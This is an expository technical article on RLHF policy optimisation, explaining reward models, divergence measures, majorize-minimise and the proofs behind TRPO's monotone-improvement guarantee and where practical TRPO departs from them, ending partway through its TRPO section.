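# Surrogate objectives and monotone improvement guarantees in RLHF policy optimisation

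## Policies, reward models and the majorize-minimise idea

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for one. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT's release later that year made the method widely known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one stage of a longer process called "post-training", which also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

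The last step of RLHF often uses algorithms descended from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). In its idealised form, TRPO comes with a proof that no update can lower the expected reward. The proof applies majorize-minimise, an older principle from numerical analysis, to policy training.

### The RLHF loop

A language model defines a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions, usually because its developers have fine-tuned it on written demonstrations. A frozen copy of this model is the reference policy.

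Developers then collect comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They published 64,832 of these comparisons. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, since two InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

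A second network, the reward model, turns these comparisons into a numerical score. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. A response has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The developer fits the reward model by logistic regression on reward differences, choosing the scores $\hat r$ that make the observed choices most likely. This means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected.

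The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted preference. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula also assumes, among other things, that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them and that it doesn't matter which annotator is judging. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

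If the assumptions hold and the scheme for choosing pairs is fixed, maximum likelihood recovers the true rewards, up to the arbitrary constant, as the amount of data grows. With limited data it can go badly wrong. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example in which three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. With probability 0.27, the third response wins that single comparison. No finite scores then maximise the likelihood, because raising the third response's score always improves the fit. A policy that maximises the fitted score will choose the third response, even though its true reward is 0. This is a problem of coverage, meaning how well the reward model's training data represent the responses that the policy will produce. No dataset of comparisons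 comes close to covering all the responses a language model could write, so the reward model has to generalise.

With the reward model in place, the developer trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL, defined below, measures the distance between the two policies, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, already included this penalty. Stiennon and colleagues explain that it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps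 the outputs near those on which they trained the reward model. Their work and InstructGPT both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO, as the optimiser. Developers can then gather fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses and repeat the loop.

### Return, advantage and the two rewards

Reinforcement learning theory describes an agent that takes actions in a series of states. The return is the total reward over an episode, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. In RLHF an episode is one response. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward model's score arrives only at the end. Implementations usually don't discount later rewards, so apart from the KL penalty the return is the score of the finished response.

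The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the current policy's average at that state. Suppose the current policy earns an average final score of 2.0 when continuing from a half-written sentence, but 2.5 when the next token is "however". The advantage of "however" at that point is +0.5. Advantages at any state average to zero over the policy's own choices, so an algorithm improves the policy by moving probability from tokens with negative advantage to tokens with positive advantage.

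All of this works for any reward, so it matters which one the algorithm receives. The true reward $r$ is what people want maximised. The proxy reward $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. Their difference for a given response, $e = \hat r - r$, is the reward error. Stiennon and colleagues measured one systematic part of this error, a bias towards longer summaries. They had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, then looked at the edits that also shortened them. Other human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

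The true reward is an idealisation. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they make no claim about human values at large. But true reward must still be distinguished from proxy reward to define over-optimisation, which occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. This happened in the early summarisation work, where labellers came to like the summaries less as optimisation against the reward model continued.

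### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Both the KL penalty and the proofs about policy updates need a number for the distance between two policies. Three such measures recur. For distributions $P$ (say, the new policy's) and $Q$ (an older one's) over responses $y$, they are total variation (TV), Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and chi-squared divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

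$$\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

$$\chi^2(P \Vert Q) = \sum_y Q(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^2 - 1$$

In this example, a prompt has only two possible responses, one common and one rare. The old policy $Q$ gives them probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the new policy $P$ gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The middle column below shows the three values, calculated with natural logarithms. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for an old policy that gave the rare response a probability of only 0.001.

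| Measure | Rare response goes from 1% to 10% | Rare response goes from 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| KL | 0.144 | 0.367 |
| Chi-squared | 0.818 | 9.811 |

Total variation barely changes between the two cases, KL grows about two and a half times, and chi-squared grows twelvefold. Total variation relates most directly to reward, because if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the average rewards under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Chi-squared matters because it is large when responses that are rare under $Q$ become common under the new policy. A reward model can score such responses very inaccurately and still have a small average error on samples from $Q$, because they hardly ever appear there.

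Algorithms tend to control KL, since they can estimate it from the log-probabilities of sampled tokens. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a limit on KL into a limit on total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, \mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q)}.$$

In the first case above, the inequality guarantees that total variation is at most 0.27; the actual value is 0.09. The inequality has no converse, so a small total variation does not guarantee a small KL. If $P$ gives a tiny probability to a response that has zero probability under $Q$, KL is infinite, but total variation can still be tiny.

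### Majorize-minimise and its mirror

Majorize-minimise replaces a hard optimisation problem with a series of easier ones. Chi and Lange (2012), in *A Look at the Generalized Heron Problem through the Lens of Majorization-Minimization*, trace the principle to the numerical analysts Ortega and Rheinboldt and report that its main use is now in computational statistics. To minimise a function $f$, one builds at the current point $x_k$ a second function $g(\cdot \mid x_k)$ that meets two conditions. It touches $f$ at the current point, so $g(x_k \mid x_k) = f(x_k)$, and it never dips below $f$ anywhere, so $g(x \mid x_k) \ge f(x)$ for all $x$. The next point $x_{k+1}$ is the minimum of $g$. Progress then follows in three steps:

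$$f(x_{k+1}) \;\le\; g(x_{k+1} \mid x_k) \;\le\; g(x_k \mid x_k) \;=\; f(x_k).$$

The first step holds because $g$ lies on or above $f$, the second because $x_{k+1}$ minimises $g$, and the third because the two functions are equal at $x_k$. The second step also holds if $x_{k+1}$ is any point where $g$ is no higher than at $x_k$, so a full minimisation is unnecessary.

The Bradley–Terry loss itself gives a convenient example. Four labellers compare responses A and B, and three prefer A. Let $d$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The average loss is

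$$f(d) = \tfrac34 \log(1+e^{-d}) + \tfrac14 \log(1+e^{d}).$$

Streeter (2023), in *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms*, illustrates the method with the function $\log(1+e^x)$, from which this loss is built. Its second derivative never exceeds 1/4, so a parabola with the right slope and a squared term of 1/8 stays above it. Start at $d=0$, where the loss is 0.693 and the slope is −0.25. The majorizer is

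$$g(d \mid 0) = 0.693 - 0.25\,d + \tfrac18 d^2.$$

The surrogate has its minimum at $d=1$, where it equals 0.568. The actual loss there is 0.563, so the chain of inequalities is 0.563 ≤ 0.568 ≤ 0.693. A second round moves $d$ to 1.076 and lowers the loss to 0.5624, very close to its minimum of 0.5623 at $d = \log 3 \approx 1.099$. At that minimum, the model predicts that 75% of labellers prefer A, which matches the observed share.

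Replacing the 1/8 with 1/40 gives a parabola that still touches the loss at $d=0$ with the same slope but no longer stays above it. The parabola has its minimum, 0.068, at $d=5$, but the actual loss there is 1.257, almost twice the starting loss. Minimising a function that agrees with the objective near the current point can therefore make the objective worse.

For maximisation one turns everything upside down. A minorizer $M(\cdot \mid \pi_k)$ of the expected return equals $J$ at the current policy $\pi_k$ and never exceeds it elsewhere. Choosing $\pi_{k+1}$ to maximise $M$ gives

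$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \;\ge\; M(\pi_{k+1} \mid \pi_k) \;\ge\; M(\pi_k \mid \pi_k) \;=\; J(\pi_k).$$

This is monotone improvement: no update lowers the expected return under the reward that the algorithm is optimising.

A KL penalty is one way to build such bounds. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) adds one to the expected cost of a control problem. KL divergence is never negative and is zero between identical policies, so the cost plus a penalty centred on the current policy majorizes the original cost. Solving the penalised problem repeatedly leads to the solution of the original one, provided the penalty is re-centred on the new policy each time. In RLHF the penalty stays centred on the reference policy, so the penalised score equals the unpenalised one only at the start of training and is a different objective from the first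 update onwards.

### Two substitutions

Before a new policy has generated any responses, an algorithm can only estimate its return. The surrogate objective is such an estimate, computed from responses sampled from the rollout policy, the one that generated the current batch. It weights each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the rollout policy, but it keeps the rollout policy's distribution of partial responses. The estimate is accurate when the two policies are close and becomes less reliable as they diverge, because the new policy would produce different partial responses. The region where the estimate remains reliable is called the trust region. TRPO's proof subtracts from the surrogate a penalty on KL divergence from the rollout policy, large enough to make the result a minorizer of the return, which is a lower bound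 that equals the return at the rollout policy.

The other substitution happens earlier, when the developer replaces the true reward with the proxy reward. People easily confuse the two substitutions because they loosely call both the surrogate objective and the reward model approximations of "the objective". A developer can check the surrogate during training by sampling from the new policy and scoring the samples with the reward model. This check cannot expose errors in the reward model, because the surrogate is also computed from that model's scores. Finding those errors requires new human judgements or another source of information about the true reward.

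Fitting a reward model also guarantees neither of the two conditions that make a minorizer useful. The proxy's zero point is arbitrary, so the proxy need not equal the true reward at the current policy. On responses outside the comparison data, it can be well above the true reward, as it was for the third response in the example from Zhu and colleagues. A proof that every update raises the expected proxy reward therefore does not by itself guarantee that the true reward rises.

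## The proof that a trust-region update cannot lower the return

TRPO's proof starts from an exact formula for the difference in return between two policies. The formula depends on which states the new policy visits, which we can't know before running it. The rest of the proof uses the states the old policy visits instead and bounds the resulting error.

The original papers consider tasks that can go on indefinitely. To keep the total reward finite, they multiply a reward received after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ these weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the return covers roughly the next 100 steps. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a)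 - V^\pi(s)$.

### The performance difference identity

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The difference in return between the new policy $\pi'$ and the old policy $\pi$ is the average discounted sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions, measured against the old policy's values. The advantage of an action is the average of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, each value $V^\pi(s_t)$ with $t \geq 1$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The new policy's discounted rewards and $-V^\pi(s_0)$ remain, and their sum averages to $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$.

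Here is a small example without discounting. A response has two sentences, and the policy can add a caveat to each. The reward is 0 for no caveats, 1 for one caveat and −10 for two. The old policy never adds a caveat, and the new policy adds one to each sentence independently with probability $q$. The new policy writes exactly one caveat with probability $2q(1-q)$ and two with probability $q^2$, so its expected return is $2q - 12q^2$.

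The identity gives the same answer. Under the old policy's values, a caveat in the first sentence has an advantage of +1. A caveat in the second sentence also has an advantage of +1 if the first has none, but −11 if the first has one, because the reward drops from 1 to −10. The new policy's expected advantages are $q$ for the first sentence and $(1-q)q - 11q^2$ for the second, which add up to $2q - 12q^2$.

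Grouping the terms by state instead of by time gives the form that later papers use:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the new policy's state distribution, the share of discounted time it spends in each state. If the new policy's average advantage is zero or more at every state, its return cannot be lower than the old policy's, whatever $d^{\pi'}$ is. With estimated advantages, though, the average advantage will usually be negative at some states after an update. The change in return then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, which any change to the policy can alter.

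### A surrogate with the old state distribution

The surrogate objective keeps the new policy's action probabilities but uses the old policy's state distribution:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The surrogate equals the return when $\pi' = \pi$, because the advantages then average to zero at every state.

The surrogate and the true return also have the same gradient at the old policy. By the product rule, a small policy change affects the identity in two ways. It changes the action probabilities at the states the old policy visits, and the surrogate includes this effect. It also changes how often the agent visits each state. The second effect is multiplied by the state's average advantage, which is zero at the old policy, so it contributes nothing to first order.

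In the caveat example, the old policy never produces a first sentence with a caveat, so the advantage of −11 never enters the surrogate. The surrogate's estimate is $2q$:

| Probability of a caveat, $q$ | Surrogate's estimate | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

The two columns nearly agree for small $q$, but the actual return peaks at $q = 1/12$ and then falls while the surrogate keeps rising. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that matching gradients show that a sufficiently small step will raise the return, but not how large the step can be.

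### Conservative policy iteration

Policy iteration, the textbook method, switches at each state to the action with the largest advantage. This is safe if the advantages are exact, because every term in the identity is then at least zero. Kakade and Langford worried about approximate values. They quote an earlier result that limits the harm: if an estimated value function is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_V$ at any state, switching to its preferred actions lowers the return by at most

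$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_V}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 198. Kakade and Langford scale returns to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward $R$. If $R = 1$ and the estimate is accurate to within 0.01 at every state, the result still allows a loss of 1.98, almost twice the full range of returns. It is informative only if the largest error is below about 0.005.

Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way to the preferred policy $\pi'$:

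$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

At each step, the new policy follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. The caveat example is such an update, where $\pi'$ always adds a caveat and $\alpha = q$. There, $\pi'$ is better at every state the old policy visits and much worse at one state the old policy never visits. Conservative policy iteration allows this because it requires only a positive policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$, which is the average advantage of the actions chosen by $\pi'$ over the states the old policy visits.

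Let $\varepsilon'$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of $\pi'$. In Kakade and Langford's scaling, the change in return is at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The first term is the gain predicted by the surrogate, and the second is a penalty for the change in the state distribution. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, the agent has taken no action from $\pi'$ before step $t$. In that case its state has the same distribution as under the old policy, and the surrogate is accurate for that step. Otherwise, the average advantage of $\pi'$ at the new state differs from that at the old one by at most $2\varepsilon'$. Adding these errors over time gives the penalty. For small $\alpha$, the penalty grows with $\alpha^2$ while the gain grows with $\alpha$, so the gain exceeds the penalty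 when the step is small enough.

Kakade and Langford also show that a step size of $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, this $\alpha$ is 0.00025. The new policy then takes one action in 4,000 from $\pi'$, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The full algorithm estimates the policy advantage from samples and stops once the estimate is too small. If the method that proposes $\pi'$ comes within $u$ of the best available policy advantage, then with high probability the algorithm improves the return at every update and stops after at most $72R^2/u^2$ proposals, or 7,200 if $R = 1$ and $u = 0.1$.

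A steadily improving policy can still end up far from the best one. The gap depends on whether the final policy visits the states an optimal policy would visit. If it almost never reaches an important state, large advantages there add almost nothing to the policy's average advantage. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states in which an agent acting at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, its samples give no information about which actions help.

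They therefore assume that the agent can restart from a broad range of states. The guarantee covers the return averaged over those restarts. They concede that an update cannot always improve both this average and the return from the task's real starting states. An optimal policy is best on both measures, but an update that raises one can lower the other.

### TRPO's theorem

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks. After a hundred updates, the policy is a blend of a hundred and one networks, and the developer has to keep all of them. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies by replacing the mixing weight with total variation. Let $\alpha$ now be the largest total variation between the two policies' action distributions at any state, and let $\varepsilon = \max_{s,a}|A^\pi(s,a)|$ be the largest absolute advantage. Their Theorem 1 is

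$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - C\alpha^2, \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The main proof uses coupling, which here means running both policies with the same random numbers. If the total variation distance between two action distributions is at most $\alpha$, we can sample from both so that the actions match with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Two agents coupled in this way visit the same states until they first choose different actions.

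Two facts then limit the surrogate's error. Write $\bar{A}(s)$ for the new policy's average advantage at state $s$. The old policy's average advantage there is zero, so only disagreements contribute to $\bar A(s)$. They have probability at most $\alpha$, and each changes the advantage by at most $2\varepsilon$, so $|\bar{A}(s)| \le 2\alpha\varepsilon$. Moreover, the agents can be in different states at step $t$ only if they have already disagreed, which has probability at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. When they are in different states, their values of $\bar A$ differ by at most $4\alpha\varepsilon$. The total error is therefore at most

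$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \cdot 4\alpha\varepsilon\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big) = \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))} \;\le\; \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

The surrogate accounts correctly for the first disagreement between the policies, so an error requires at least two disagreements. This is where the $\alpha^2$ comes from. Likewise, the surrogate's error in the caveat example is $12q^2$, where $q^2$ is the probability of two caveats.

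Schulman and colleagues give a second proof using matrix algebra. They expand the difference in return as a series in the change to the state-transition matrix. The first term is exactly the gain predicted by the surrogate. The remainder contains the change twice, which again gives $\alpha^2$ and the same constant.

The inequality $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}$ allows the maximum KL divergence over states to replace $\alpha^2$. Pinsker's inequality is tighter by a factor of two and would halve the penalty. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, starts from Schulman and colleagues' bound and uses Pinsker's inequality to convert total variation to KL. KL isn't symmetric, but *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds with KL in either direction because total variation is symmetric.

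The penalised surrogate can now serve as the minorizer in the maximising counterpart of majorize-minimise, which Schulman and colleagues call minorization-maximization:

$$M(\pi' \mid \pi_k) = L_{\pi_k}(\pi') - C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

By the theorem, $M(\pi' \mid \pi_k)$ never exceeds $J(\pi')$. At $\pi' = \pi_k$ the KL divergence is zero and the surrogate equals the return, so $M(\pi_k \mid \pi_k) = J(\pi_k)$. These are the two conditions for a minorizer, so choosing $\pi_{k+1}$ to maximise $M(\cdot \mid \pi_k)$ guarantees that $J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k)$.

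*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same argument with total variation in the penalty, without converting it to KL. In either form, the argument still holds when the maximisation covers only the policies that the neural network can represent. The current policy is always one of them, so the maximum of $M$ over them is at least $J(\pi_k)$.

### From the maximum divergence to an average

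The penalty depends on the state where the policy changes most. A large change at a state the agent almost never reaches therefore costs as much as one at a state it visits constantly. An agent that doesn't know the full set of states cannot calculate the maximum at all. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced it with an average over the states that the old policy visits, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the result to analyse trust-region updates. Their bound is

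$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A^\pi(s,a) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(s)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ is the total variation between the two policies at state $s$ and $\varepsilon' = \max_s |\bar A(s)|$ is the largest average advantage of the new policy at any state.

The proof compares the two state distributions directly. Replacing $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^\pi$ in the identity changes the average of $\bar A$ by at most $\varepsilon'$ times the summed absolute difference between the distributions. Achiam then shows that this difference is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation between the policies. Multiplying this bound by $\varepsilon'$ gives the penalty.

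TRPO's theorem is a special case of the new bound. Replacing the average total variation with its maximum, and using $\varepsilon' \le 2\alpha\varepsilon$ from the coupling proof, gives TRPO's penalty, $4\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$.

However, $\varepsilon'$ is still a maximum over all states, and it changes with every candidate policy. Achiam's algorithm removes the dependence on the candidate by replacing $\varepsilon'$ with the fixed quantity $\varepsilon$, the largest single advantage. The bound stays valid, but it becomes too weak to use when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The surrogate's gain is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation, while the penalty is now $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the same quantity. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty is at least 99 times the gain, so the objective is highest when the policy doesn't change, which still satisfies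 the guarantee that returns never fall.

Achiam and colleagues also ask what happens if one gives up the penalty and instead maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL below a limit $\delta$. The current policy satisfies the limit and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the chosen policy's gain is at least zero. Pinsker's inequality then gives a worst case for each update:

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

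This bound limits the loss in return but no longer rules one out. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon' = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 1,400. By the performance difference identity alone, no update with $\varepsilon' = 1$ can lose more than 100, so the worst-case formula gives a tighter limit only when $\delta$ is below about $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* applies the same analysis to agents that must keep certain costs below a set level, such as a robot that must not damage itself. The formula bounds how far one update can push the expected cost past that level, with the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

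### How small the certified steps are

TRPO's theorem does allow real gains, but only from very small steps. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1. The penalty coefficient is then

$$C = \frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.99}{0.01^2} = 39{,}600.$$

The surrogate's gain is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 times the maximum total variation. By Pinsker's inequality this is at most $200\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the maximum over states. For the bound to certify a gain, the surrogate's gain must exceed the penalty, which requires

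$$39{,}600\,\mathrm{KL} < 200\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{KL} < 1.3 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Moving a single token from a probability of 50% to 50.25% uses all of this. The bound can guarantee a gain of at most 0.13, at a KL of about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, on a scale where the return could in principle change by 100. Even that gain would require every shift of probability to be from an action with advantage −1 to one with advantage +1.

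Rescaling the rewards makes no difference to the KL limit. The largest advantage $\varepsilon$ multiplies both the gain and the penalty, so it cancels and leaves $\mathrm{KL} < (1-\gamma)^2/8\gamma^2$. The discount factor matters a great deal:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Penalty coefficient $C$ (largest advantage 1) | Largest KL with a certifiable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |
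| 0.99 | 39,600 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.999 | 3,996,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Using Pinsker's inequality in the penalty as well would raise these limits fourfold, to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that steps with the theoretical coefficient "would be very small", and their practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a limit on average KL. Language models are usually trained without discounting, which makes $C$ infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the bound ill-defined in that case and derives versions for finite-length responses.

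A larger step does not necessarily lower the return. The bound assumes that every disagreement between the policies leads to the worst possible later states, but in most tasks the consequences are less severe. In the caveat example, the return improves for any $q$ below 1/6. The calculation shows that, at this discount, the theorem gives no guarantee for an update with a maximum KL of, say, 0.01, so evidence that such updates work has to come from experiments.

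### What the proof assumes

Schulman and colleagues' idealised algorithm uses exact advantages. In practice, a developer estimates them from limited samples, often with a second neural network. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theory behind conservative policy iteration, TRPO and PPO needs accurate values for essentially every state-action pair, which a network that generalises from samples cannot be expected to provide.

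Achiam's 2016 paper calculates the price of estimation error. If the estimated advantages at state $s$ are wrong by at most $c(s)$ for any action, the penalty on total variation at that state becomes

$$2\left(c(s) + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma}\right)\mathrm{TV}(s).$$

As steps get smaller, the second part shrinks quadratically, because $\varepsilon'$ also shrinks with the step, and it eventually drops below the gain. The part with $c(s)$ shrinks only in proportion to the step, as the gain does, so if the errors can be as large as the estimated advantages, no step has a certified gain. A developer would also need to know $c(s)$, which depends on actions that may never have appeared in the samples.

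Eshwar and colleagues instead change how the algorithm estimates values. Their method, Reliable Policy Iteration, accepts only estimates that satisfy an inequality between each state's value and the values of the states that follow it. The inequality ensures that the estimates never exceed the policy's true values, and the algorithm never lowers an estimate from one update to the next. This guarantee is weaker than monotone improvement because the actual return can fall after an update, though never below the estimate. A conservative variant uses mixture updates and has a bound on the improvement at each step.

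The theorem also requires a known limit on the advantage. The constant $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all states and actions, and samples can show only that it is at least as large as the largest value seen. According to *Align and Filter* (2026), the lower bound is hard to optimise exactly because a maximum of this kind is hard to evaluate. Achiam describes using either a worst-case value, which keeps the guarantee but may make the steps too small, or a heuristic value, which allows larger steps but may let the return fall. In RLHF, if the scores lie within a known range and the reward has no KL penalty, the advantage can't exceed the width of that range, since it is a difference between two average scores.

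Finally, the proof guarantees improvement in what people care about only if its reward measures that, whereas RLHF uses a proxy reward. The reward must also stay fixed. If the developer retrains the reward model between rounds, $J$ changes, and a policy whose return rose at every update under the old model may score lower under the new one than the policy it replaced.

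## How much of the proof TRPO and PPO keep

The idealised algorithm is infeasible on large tasks because it needs exact advantages, the largest KL divergence over all states and an exact maximum of its objective. TRPO replaces each of these with a computable approximation, and PPO simplifies the method further. Neither algorithm keeps the guarantee of monotone improvement, although both usually raise the return over a training run.

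### TRPO's departures from its theorem

Schulman and colleagues first replace the penalty with a limit, so TRPO maximises the surrogate over policies whose KL divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$. They do this because the theoretical penalty coefficient makes steps too small, and they found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably. But without its penalty the surrogate is not a lower bound on the return, so an update can raise the surrogate while lowering the return.

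A TRPO update lowers the return in the caveat example, where a two-sentence response earns 0 for no caveats, 1 for one caveat and −10 for two. Suppose the old policy adds a caveat to each sentence with probability 0.08. Its return is 0.0832, almost the best possible. The surrogate still slopes slightly upwards there, so TRPO raises the probability until it reaches the KL limit. With $\delta = 0.01$, it stops at 0.124. The surrogate predicts a return of 0.087 at that probability, but the actual return is 0.063, about a quarter lower than before the update. Estimation error does not cause the drop, because the advantages in this calculation are exact.

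The next change is to limit the average KL over the states the old policy visits, because a separate limit at every state is impractical. This lets the policy change a lot at rare states. If a state accounts for one visit in a thousand, the KL there can be almost 10 while the average stays below 0.01. Schulman and colleagues could test a limit on the maximum KL only on cart-pole, a small task where a policy with six parameters balances a pole on a moving cart. The policy learned somewhat more slowly with that limit than with the average one, and they concluded that the two have similar effects.

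TRPO then estimates the surrogate and the average KL from a batch of samples instead of computing the exact expectations. Each update used 50,000 simulated steps for a swimming robot and a million for hopping and walking robots. TRPO estimates the value of each action by adding up the rewards that followed it. The paper also describes a "vine" scheme, which returns the simulator to a chosen state and tries several actions from there. This makes the estimates less noisy but needs many more simulated steps. With either scheme, an update can raise the surrogate on the batch while lowering its true expected value.

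Finally, TRPO only approximates the maximisation. It treats the surrogate as linear and the average KL as quadratic near the old policy. If $g$ is the surrogate's gradient and $F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL, the update to the network's parameters is

$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s^\top F s}}\; s, \qquad s \approx F^{-1} g.$$

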